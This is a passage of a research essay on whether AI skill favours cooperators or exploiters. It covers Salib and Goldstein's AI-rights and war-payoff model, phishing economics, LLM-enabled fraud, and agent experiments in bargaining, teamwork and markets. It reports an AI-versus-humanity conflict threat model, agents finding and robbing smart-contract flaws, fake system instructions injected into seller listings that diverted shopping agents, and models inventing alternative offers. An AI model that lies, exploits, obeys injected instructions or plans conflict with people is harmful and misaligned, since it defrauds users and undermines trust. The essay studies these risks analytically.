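Salib and Goldstein use figures like those in the first row, where the case for peace is strong. They agree that rights would not restrain an AI that could win at almost no cost and had no use for human work, but they expect only an extremely powerful AI to reach that point. In the table, war already has a slightly higher payoff than peace at a 90% chance of winning and 10% destruction. At a 99% chance and 2% destruction, trade with people would have to bring in 47 a year instead of 30 to keep the peace. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The disagreement is about how soon an AI could be that confident of winning, and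 whether human work would still be worth much to it by then.

People could also make victory less valuable. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if people were about to lose. In the last row of the table, war stops being the better option if it destroys about a fifth of all resources instead of 2%. The threat would have to be believable, and the system would have to be safe from accidents and sabotage.

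There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither study involved a party that could easily eliminate the other, so they provide little evidence about a far stronger AI.

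A footnote in Salib and Goldstein's article describes how the Portuguese Inquisition singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent and made its victims surrender all their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they could not recover loans from people in prison. Portugal lost much of its trade, but the Inquisition kept the assets. The article's model treats all people as one player and all AIs as another, but one company, government or AI might gain from an attack that badly harmed its own side.

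Even when peace is worth more than a successful attack, each side has to trust the other. Suppose future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, while an attack brings 5,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 against one that also attacks. A peaceful side that is attacked gets nothing. Peace is then the better choice only if a side thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting AIs rights early, while people can still control them and have more to lose by sharing the gains, because doing so then would be a credible sign of peaceful intentions.

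AIs that own property may also grow stronger, which would put people in the position of the declining state. Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts avoid this problem because they benefit both sides. But a peaceful division of the valley would also have benefited both states, and the declining state still had no guarantee of its future share. People would have such a guarantee only if AIs still needed them after becoming stronger. Salib and Goldstein recognise part of this danger and would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

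They also argue that rights would at worst delay a conflict that would otherwise be almost certain. This argument assumes that people and AIs start out in a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of conflict without rights were only 10%, rights that let AIs become strong enough to win easily could put people in more danger.

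## Does cheap, automated predation remove the limit?

An exploiter who can take a little from each of millions of people doesn't need to take much from any one of them. The positive-sum argument relies on a limit per victim, since nobody can lose more than their exploitable holdings. But if a fraudster can reach a million people who each have 2,000 dollars to lose, the combined limit is 2 billion dollars. Any fraudster is likely to collect far less than that, because each attempt costs money and few people fall for it.

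### Who is worth attacking

Attacking someone pays on average if:

success rate × loot > cost per target

Suppose a fraud works on one person in 1,000 and costs 5 dollars per person to attempt. The fraudster spends 5,000 dollars on average for each success, so it is unprofitable to target people with less than that to lose. If software cuts the cost to 5 cents per person, anyone with more than 50 dollars to lose becomes a profitable target.

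In a hypothetical region, 100,000 people have 10,000 dollars each and 900,000 have 500. At 5 dollars per attempt, a fraudster approaches only the richer group, spends 500,000 dollars, and takes 1 million from 100 victims. At 5 cents, approaching everyone costs 50,000 dollars and brings in 1.45 million from 1,000 victims. The fraudster's profit rises from 500,000 dollars to 1.4 million, although the targets are no richer and the fraud is no more convincing.

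Skill at understanding people raises a predator's success rate. If better-judged messages work on one person in 100, even an attempt that costs 5 dollars is profitable on average against anyone with more than 500 dollars to take.

The simple market of traders and swindlers leaves out this advantage, because everyone in it meets one partner at a time. If each swindler could rob 100 people in the time an honest trader needs for one deal, honest traders would have to protect more than 99% of the new surplus to gain more per person than swindlers.

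### Phishing as an overused commons

Cheap attacks also attract more attackers. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, applied the economics of sea fishing to phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to steal passwords. Because anyone can fish in the open sea, boats keep arriving until fishing pays no better than other work, and by then few fish may be left.

In the phishing model, the fish are the money that people could be tricked into losing. This pool grows as new users and new money come online. Each theft shrinks it, often by more than the sum stolen, because victims become more careful with what they have left. If phishers keep their effort constant, the pool settles at a size where its growth replaces what they take. More phishing increases the total stolen up to a point, beyond which it shrinks the pool so much that the total falls.

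Phishers cannot keep others out, so newcomers join until the average return just covers their costs, including the wages they give up, as with the dishwashers who turn to theft. A tool that makes phishing cheaper therefore soon lowers the average return too.

Suppose phishers together send E million messages a month and steal 60 − E dollars per thousand messages (the numbers are invented). The table compares open entry with a single gang that keeps everyone else out and sends the most profitable number of messages.

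| Cost per thousand messages | Open entry: messages | Open entry: total stolen | One gang: total stolen | One gang: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 million | $500,000 | $275,000 | $25,000 |
| $30 | 30 million | $900,000 | $675,000 | $225,000 |
| $10 | 50 million | $500,000 | $875,000 | $625,000 |
| $1 | 59 million | $59,000 | $900,000 | $870,000 |

With open entry, phishers' total costs equal the total they steal in every row. The total stolen peaks when the cost is 30 dollars and falls as phishing gets cheaper than that. Herley and Florêncio thought phishing had passed this peak by 2008 and that losses were probably falling. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley explains that automation turns phishing into low-skill work, which pays poorly.

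Herley and Florêncio base their estimate of phishing losses on two measurements of how many people type a password into a phishing site. One followed 436,000 users of a browser toolbar for three weeks, and the other estimated the number of victims per phishing site from visitor statistics. The results were similar, at 0.4% and 0.34% of people a year. They assume that half of these people lose money, and that each loses 200 dollars, the median in a survey by the research firm Gartner. On these assumptions, Americans lose 61 million dollars a year, about a fiftieth of Gartner's own estimate. Other researchers had counted 113,000 participants in an online market for stolen data. If those participants had shared the 61 million dollars equally, each would have received about 540 dollars.

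The estimate's main weakness is that it uses the median loss of 200 dollars. Total losses depend on the mean, which was 886 dollars in the same survey and would raise the estimate to about 270 million dollars. Herley and Florêncio distrusted the mean because a few people who exaggerate their losses can distort it. In a government survey on identity theft, including one doubtful claim of 485,000 dollars would have raised the national estimate from 15.6 billion dollars to 27.9 billion. But if a few victims really do lose very large sums, an estimate based on the median leaves out most of the losses.

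### Why crowding does less for victims

This crowding supports the positive-sum argument as a claim about relative gain, because cooperators who gain even a little do better than attackers who gain nothing.

Victims benefit less than the fall in theft suggests. When the cost in the table falls from 30 dollars to 1 dollar under open entry, the total stolen falls by 93%, but the number of messages nearly doubles. If each message takes two seconds to deal with and people's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, the total harm falls by only 42%, from about 1.23 million dollars to 715,000. As with spam, most of the remaining harm falls on people who never lose money to the attackers. Herley and Florêncio consider the loss of trust in email and online shopping more serious than the thefts.

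Lower costs also reduce theft only if new gangs can enter freely. In the table, a gang that can keep rivals out steals more as its costs fall. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans 7.2 billion dollars in 2025, largely to organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Setting up such an operation takes far more than a computer and a list of email addresses, so newcomers can't compete away its profits as easily. The workers are also victims, and the gangs' low labour costs make more targets worth pursuing.

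Even with open entry, competition takes time to eliminate high profits. Herley and Florêncio mention English privateers who plundered Spanish and French ships from 1625 and earned unusually high profits at first. Competition eliminated those profits within four years. If new tools for fraud appear every few months, some attackers may always be in the profitable early stage of using one.

Cheaper tools can also increase thefts if attacks were rare because they were too expensive. In the table, lowering the cost from $50 to $30 raises the total stolen from $500,000 to $900,000, even with open entry.

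### Attacks that used to cost too much

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) argues that language models make many such attacks affordable. Criminals used to have to choose between spending weeks on one rich target, such as a bank, and sending the same crude attack to millions of people. Most people had little reason to fear an attack tailored to them, because they had less to lose than a skilled criminal's time cost. A language model can study each victim separately at low cost.

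Carlini and colleagues calculate the value of an attack as:

profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack

Preparation costs explain why criminals mostly left small targets alone. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. If preparation costs $1,000, an attacker may need several thousand potential victims to make a profit. If it costs a few dollars, thousands of little-used programs become worth attacking.

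In early 2025, many of these attacks still cost more than they were likely to bring in. In one test, a model checked 200 little-used browser extensions for 270 dollars and found three serious flaws, at a cost of 90 dollars each. Companies with millions of users paid an average of 501 dollars for reports of this type of flaw, so a flaw that exposed fewer than a thousand people was unlikely to be worth much. But model prices were falling quickly. On another task, a small model did better than GPT-4 had at its launch for less than a hundredth of the price, a fall that would cut 5 dollars per target to less than 5 cents.

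Attackers can also tolerate unreliable models. As Carlini and colleagues point out, if a model's mistakes ruin 10% of its attacks, the attacker loses only about 10% of the revenue. An honest firm whose AI agent botched 10% of its contracts could lose many of its customers.

### Simulated theft, measured in dollars

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out without human approval, so researchers can attack a copy and measure how much they would have stolen. In a project with Anthropic's fellows programme in late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. The agents stole a simulated $4.6 million, compared with $5,000 for the agents of a year earlier.

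The amount stolen still depended mainly on how much a contract held, not on how complex the attack was. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money stolen.

All of these contracts were already known to be vulnerable, so the test couldn't show whether searching for victims would be profitable. The researchers therefore tried 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 found two that it could rob, for $3,694 in total. Each attempt cost about $1.22, and the whole search cost $3,476. The thefts had to bring in $1,738 each on average to cover that cost, and they brought in $1,847. If attempts became ten times cheaper, an average of $174 would be enough at the same success rate.

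Crowding affects this kind of theft too, because only one thief can take a given sum. If ten attackers had each searched all 2,849 contracts, they would have spent a total of 34,760 dollars competing for 3,694 dollars.

The people who run the contracts can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do. On these figures, the average contract stood to lose about 1.30 dollars and a check cost 1.22, so checking would have been barely worthwhile if it was as thorough as the attack. But when Xiao and colleagues warned the developers of one vulnerable contract, they got no answer, and they had no way to contact the developers of the other. A volunteer rescued the money in the first contract, but a real attacker took about 1,000 dollars from the second four days after the AI agent found the flaw.

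### How much fraud do official figures attribute to AI?

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI linked $893 million of this, or 4.3%, to AI. Even if there had been no AI-related fraud in 2024, AI-linked losses would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

The true share is probably higher, because victims may not notice that a fraudster used AI. The FBI says this about investment scams, where complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million out of $8.65 billion. But some of these scams might have succeeded without AI.

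Other organisations offer little more on AI's share of fraud. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, received reports of about 16 billion dollars in fraud losses in 2025, a record, but its announcement gives no figure for AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports the British banking trade body UK Finance's view that AI has lowered the barrier to entry for criminals, but gives no share either. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) includes unreported losses in its estimate and puts AI-enabled fraud at 6.3 billion dollars. The campaign group's estimate builds on the FBI's data, so it is not independent evidence of AI's share.

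If cheap automation were the main cause of rising losses, we would expect many more victims, each losing a small sum. British figures partly fit this. Payment Expert (2026) reports that confirmed fraud cases rose by 11% in 2025 to a record 4.06 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud, mostly on cards, fell by 5% to 703 million pounds. But losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves, rose by 19% to 576 million pounds. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) found more frequent but smaller frauds in early 2026, averaging 676 pounds. Firms told Open Banking Limited that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different.

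Reported American losses had risen by nearly 430% since 2020, largely because more people lost $100,000 or more, according to FTC testimony quoted by The Daily Hodl (2026). In some scams, fraudsters pose as a bank and persuade people to move their savings somewhere "safe". The FTC notes that victims' losses are "often limited only by their available funds".

Herley and Florêncio's account still fits simple phishing reasonably well. Phishing and spoofing made up 19% of complaints to the FBI in 2025 but only 1% of losses. Investment fraud made up 7% of complaints and 41% of losses, about $118,500 per complaint. Their prediction that phishing losses would fall looks less certain, since reported losses among people over 60 rose from $3.4 million in 2023 to $77 million in 2025. Changes in reporting may explain part of the increase, because complaints also rose seventeenfold.

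Most of the money therefore goes to frauds that take time and attention for each victim. Language models could do that work with little human effort, so if AI was linked to only a small share of losses in 2025, that is weak evidence about later years.

### Cheaper deals

Honest dealings also take time and money, because people have to find each other, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side delivers. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these transaction costs largely determine how people organise business. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to do much of this work at very low cost. People would then hand over tasks they already do and attempt others that weren't worth the effort before.

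Looking for a deal is also worthwhile only if the chance of success times the surplus exceeds the cost per approach. Suppose it takes Ana 5 euros' worth of time to contact each possible buyer for her bicycle, and one in 20 agrees to buy it. She would spend 100 euros on average to create a surplus of 40 euros, so she doesn't try to sell it. If an AI agent could contact buyers for 5 cents each, finding one would cost 1 euro on average. Ana and the buyer would together be 39 euros better off, and nobody would lose anything.

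Agents could also protect people from exploiters. Someone buying a used car, for example, could have an agent check the seller's story against many sources. Shahidi and colleagues expect identity checks and contract enforcement to become cheaper too, which would increase the secure share of the surplus.

But they leave the overall effect on welfare open. When contacting people takes little effort, a market can become congested, as when every applicant's agent applies for every job and employers have to sort through the applications. Sellers may make prices harder to compare, and others will have more reason to manipulate agents as people rely on them more. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic help with application essays can raise hiring rates significantly. Some of that gain may come at the expense of other applicants, so it could shrink once everyone has the same help.

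### Which side scales faster?

When approaching people costs almost nothing, cost no longer limits cooperators or exploiters. Which group gains more then depends on how often each person is approached, how often an approach succeeds, and how much is at stake.

Suppose cheaper deals bring each person 10 dollars a year. One in 1,000 fraud attempts succeeds and takes 2,000 dollars, so each attempt costs its target 2 dollars on average. With one attempt per person each year, people are still 8 dollars better off. With ten attempts, they lose 20 dollars to fraud and would have been better off without the new technology. If banks and email providers block 70% of those ten attempts, the loss falls to 6 dollars and people come out 4 dollars ahead. With 100 attempts, the filters would have to block more than 95% for people to gain anything.

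Filters can spread as easily as attacks, because a bank that learns to recognise a fraud can protect all its customers at once. British banks stopped 1.68 billion pounds of fraud in 2025, which Payment Expert puts at 70p of every pound attempted, apparently counting only unauthorised fraud. Filters are less useful when victims approve the payment themselves, so British rules require banks to reimburse many of these victims. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says victims recovered 88% of eligible losses in the first year. Reimbursement protects victims' savings and gives banks a reason to improve their filters, but the fraudster may still keep the money.

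Cooperators also benefit from repeat business, while fraud makes its victims more cautious. But frequent fraud makes people ignore honest strangers too, so some deals that AI agents could arrange never happen.

A small charge for contacting strangers could discourage fraud because fraudsters succeed less often per message than honest sellers. At 5 cents per message, a fraudster who succeeds once in 1,000 times pays 50 dollars for each victim, while an honest seller who succeeds once in 20 times pays 1 dollar for each sale. If AI made fraud as convincing as an honest offer, the fraudster would also pay 1 dollar for each victim, and the charge would no longer favour the honest seller.

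## What do experiments with AI agents show about who gains?

Fraud figures measure only what exploiters take. Experiments in which AI agents bargain, work and trade with each other can also show how much value a more capable agent adds to honest dealings and who gets that value.

### Bargaining over a supply contract

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

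When each of the nine models bargained with a copy of itself, the pairs reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the best possible joint surplus, before counting losses from delay. The share of surplus captured was 91.0% for the weakest model from each provider, 96.4% for the middle models and 98.9% for the flagships. Flagship pairs therefore missed only about 1% of the surplus. Beyond recovering that, better bargaining over the terms can only change how the two sides divide the surplus.

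Faster agreement could still add value. The pairs took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideally rational players would need 1.25. Liang and Xu reduced each party's profit by 10% to 60% for every extra round, so delay cost between 21% and 34% of the best possible surplus. Flagship pairs bargained for longer and therefore kept 65.3% of that surplus, no more than the weakest models, which kept 65.4%. Letting GPT-5.2 reason more before each offer shortened its negotiations and left the split about the same. But Liang and Xu treat these reductions as a stress test. A round between AI agents takes seconds, and few firms lose a tenth of a contract's value in that time.

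To see what happens when one side is more capable, they paired OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini:

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |

A buyer who upgrades while the seller still uses GPT-5-mini raises its share of the surplus by about 10 percentage points. If the seller then upgrades too, the buyer's share drops to 37.9%, below where it started. The surplus would have to grow by more than a tenth to make up for the smaller share, but moving from middle models to flagships added only 2.5 points on average. So the two upgrades together left the seller better off instead of canceling out.

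Capability rank poorly predicted which provider's models got more of the surplus. In negotiations between copies of the same model, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the flagship models negotiated with each other, Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max got only 27.3% as a seller. Liang and Xu could not tell which part of the providers' training produces these differences. A firm that wants a larger share may gain more by changing provider than by buying a more capable model from the same one.

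Both sides still gain from a deal with a tough bargainer, so tough bargaining is not exploitation. The closest thing to exploitation here was a contract that lost money for one party. The weakest models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle ones in 0.6%, and the flagships never. In most cases, a buyer overestimated its revenue and paid too much. In the simple market of traders and swindlers, skill at avoiding such losses lowers L, the loss per victim, which helps cooperators and leaves exploiters with less.

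### Do models press an advantage?

The models also did not use all of their bargaining power. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, buyers should in theory have received about 13% of the surplus, but they received 40.2%. When the seller was the impatient one, buyers received 70.9% instead of about 91%.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found an even weaker response to power in four small OpenAI models. The agents bargained over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Any price in that range creates the same $10,000 surplus, so the experiment measures only how the two sides divide it. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus.

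Shah and colleagues then varied the alternatives to a deal and the time pressure that one or both sides faced, across six scenarios. When the instructions included details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was 225,000 in every scenario and GPT-4.1-nano's was 235,000 or just below, whichever side had the advantage.

Some models also lied. The model o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models from one company are weak evidence for that, and GPT-5.2's results against GPT-5-mini contradict it. Still, an agent that overlooks its own advantage is bad at extortion, so some of the restraint in these experiments may reflect a lack of skill that later models will not share.

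### Coding teams that did worse than one agent

Agents that had to work together in early 2026 were wasting most of the surplus available to them, whereas bargaining agents had little left to find. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from real software projects. Each agent had to add one feature, and the two features required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other. A pair succeeded only if both features worked after merging.

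Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell as more agents worked together, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate, because agents agreed on who would edit which lines and then made incompatible choices about what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42% an agent ignored what its partner had said it was doing, in 32% an agent broke a promise, and in 26% communication failed, for example because an agent did not answer a question. These failures fall under three of the four abilities that Dafoe and colleagues listed in 2020.

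Newer models and better-organised teams have since closed the gap. In May 2026 results for GPT-5.5 on the benchmark's website (CooperBench, 2026), a single agent passed 56% of tasks, two equal partners with a shared code history passed 51%, and two agents with a leader, a shared task list and a shared notepad passed 61%. In a smaller test, taking away the notepad cut the team's successes from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46. The leader also merged both features into one version, a job that no one had among equal partners.

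Rules that software enforces also help. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let teams of coding agents turn repeated problems into rules, such as a required review before anyone changes shared code. They then gave the rules to new agents on a new project. The new agents' software behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2% when the system also enforced them. The additional gain from enforcement is direct evidence that binding commitments add value beyond communication.

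On 47 of the earlier coding tasks, pairs using this system succeeded 28 times, about as often as a single agent running the same model, which succeeded 26 times. Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 original tasks as broken, so the exact success rates from January are somewhat uncertain.

### Does a stronger model make a better partner?

Stronger models lose less than weaker ones when they work in pairs. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can usually solve alone and gave each of two agents half the information. The weakest of the eleven models tested lost roughly half of their success rate. The loss shrank steadily as capability rose, although even the best models lost something. Many failures began when an agent stated a fact that was in neither half of the puzzle, or never asked its partner for a missing one. Instructions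 aimed at these mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss.

*CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of simulated robots, reports a similar result for team size. The average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 changed comparatively little.

A stronger model may also gain less from a partner. In *TeamBench* (2026), where each agent can perform only its own role, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher as a team than alone. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 2.2 points higher as a team (37.8%) than alone (35.6%). When each agent can do more by itself, a team of identical agents adds less joint surplus. Agents that hold different information or own different things still have a reason to deal with each other.

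All these teamwork results support the premise that cooperative skill increases the surplus. They cannot test the rest of the argument, because both agents have the same goal and neither could gain by misleading the other.

### A market with dishonest sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some sellers misled buyers. AI agents acted for up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants. Each customer wanted particular dishes and amenities at the lowest price, and a meal that missed any requirement was worth nothing.

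When the market showed each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with an ordinary search, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These agents could not make good use of easy search, which had seemed a clear benefit for honest traders.

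In a separate test, businesses added false claims to their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others inserted fake system instructions telling the customer's agent to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted most of them. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

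The models that best resisted false claims were also among the better shoppers, which seems to support the positive-sum argument. But the researchers wrote the claims in advance and did not improve them for more capable customer models, so the result is weak evidence that a model could resist an equally capable liar. When Smith and colleagues let the deceiving agent adapt its lies during a negotiation, it gained a lot. The shopping test also counted payments to dishonest businesses, which shows what they gained but not how much worse off their customers were.

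Every model was biased toward the first offer. Customers' agents accepted it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third, so replying first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as replying late. Sellers in such a market have reason to spend money on speed instead of better food. If they all become equally fast, none gains an advantage, just as when rivals for a fixed prize all spend more.

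### Stronger and weaker agents for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 employees. In December 2025, the employees told Claude what they would sell and buy, and the agents then traded without further instructions. Each person had 100 dollars to spend. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The 186 deals made in one of the all-Opus versions, worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, took effect.

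For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are considerable given the average price of about $20, and they are pure transfers between the traders.

People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. The extra deals may have created new surplus through trades that a weaker agent would have missed. Or they may have displaced trades by people with Haiku, because each item could sell only once and budgets were limited. Comparing the two groups within a market does not show which happened.

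People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Reciprocity and repeat business protect people only if they can tell when they are getting a bad deal. People who can't tell when an honest agent does poorly for them may not notice a dishonest one either.

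When AI agents traded household items for colleagues, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or to the chance of a sale. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

### Do better reasoners contribute less?

In a public-goods game, each player can keep their money or put it into a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally among all players. Like an exploiter, a free-rider gains from others' contributions without making any.

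In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven AI agents play a 15-round game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could contribute to a shared pot, which grew by 60% before the payout. With all seven in one group, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. Each round, agents could also choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish each other, using a further 20 tokens. A punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

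Agents running on models trained to reason at length before answering mostly contributed less. Agents on Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, contributed 18.7 tokens a round, and those on GPT-4o contributed 13.7. Agents on the reasoning model o1-preview contributed 9.2, and those on o1-mini contributed 5.4. The o1-mini agents were free-riding 69% of the time, yet they finished with 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4o's agents. If all seven agents had contributed nothing and punished nobody, each would have had 40.

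More reasoning did not always reduce giving. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 12.6, but its payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0. This was probably because the agents used punishment more, and each punishment destroys 4 tokens.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results look different. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of a public-goods game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. People usually contribute a fairly large amount at first, then give less and less as they see others free-ride.

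According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models from different companies play competitive games about equally well, but their cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company trained a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did, much as it predicted the split in the supply negotiations. The effect of a new skill may therefore depend heavily on the disposition of the model that acquires it, which developers can influence separately from the skill.

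### One model on both sides

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, came closest to comparing how much the same skill helps cooperators and exploiters, by having each model write strategies for both. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write some strategies that put the group first and others that put the player first, and turned each strategy into a program. The programs then played a public-goods game, a game in which enough players have to contribute to avert a disaster, and a game in which players harvest a shared resource that they can exhaust.

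Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare ended up low.

The rules of the public-goods game made cooperation hard. A contribution of 1 paid out 2 in total, whatever the group's size, and the whole group shared it equally. A contributor therefore lost 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Players also saw only how many others had cooperated, not who, so they could not refuse to help a particular free-rider. Large anonymous populations of AI agents may well face such conditions, but reputation systems or contracts could change them.

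Even this experiment shows only which attitude earns more at the skill level of three fairly small models, not how much each side gains from added skill. To measure that, researchers would have to replace those models with stronger ones for both attitudes and compare the two increases in earnings. In the other experiments, either everyone had the same goal, one side bargained harder, or the exploiter used a fixed script.

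The experimenters also limited possible losses in advance. Nobody in the house sale could give up more than $10,000 of surplus without breaking their instructions, and Anthropic's employees each had a budget of $100. No agent could borrow in its victim's name, demand a payment every month, or send the same false offer to a million people. The positive-sum argument needs a limit on what exploiters can take, and the rules of most of these experiments set one.
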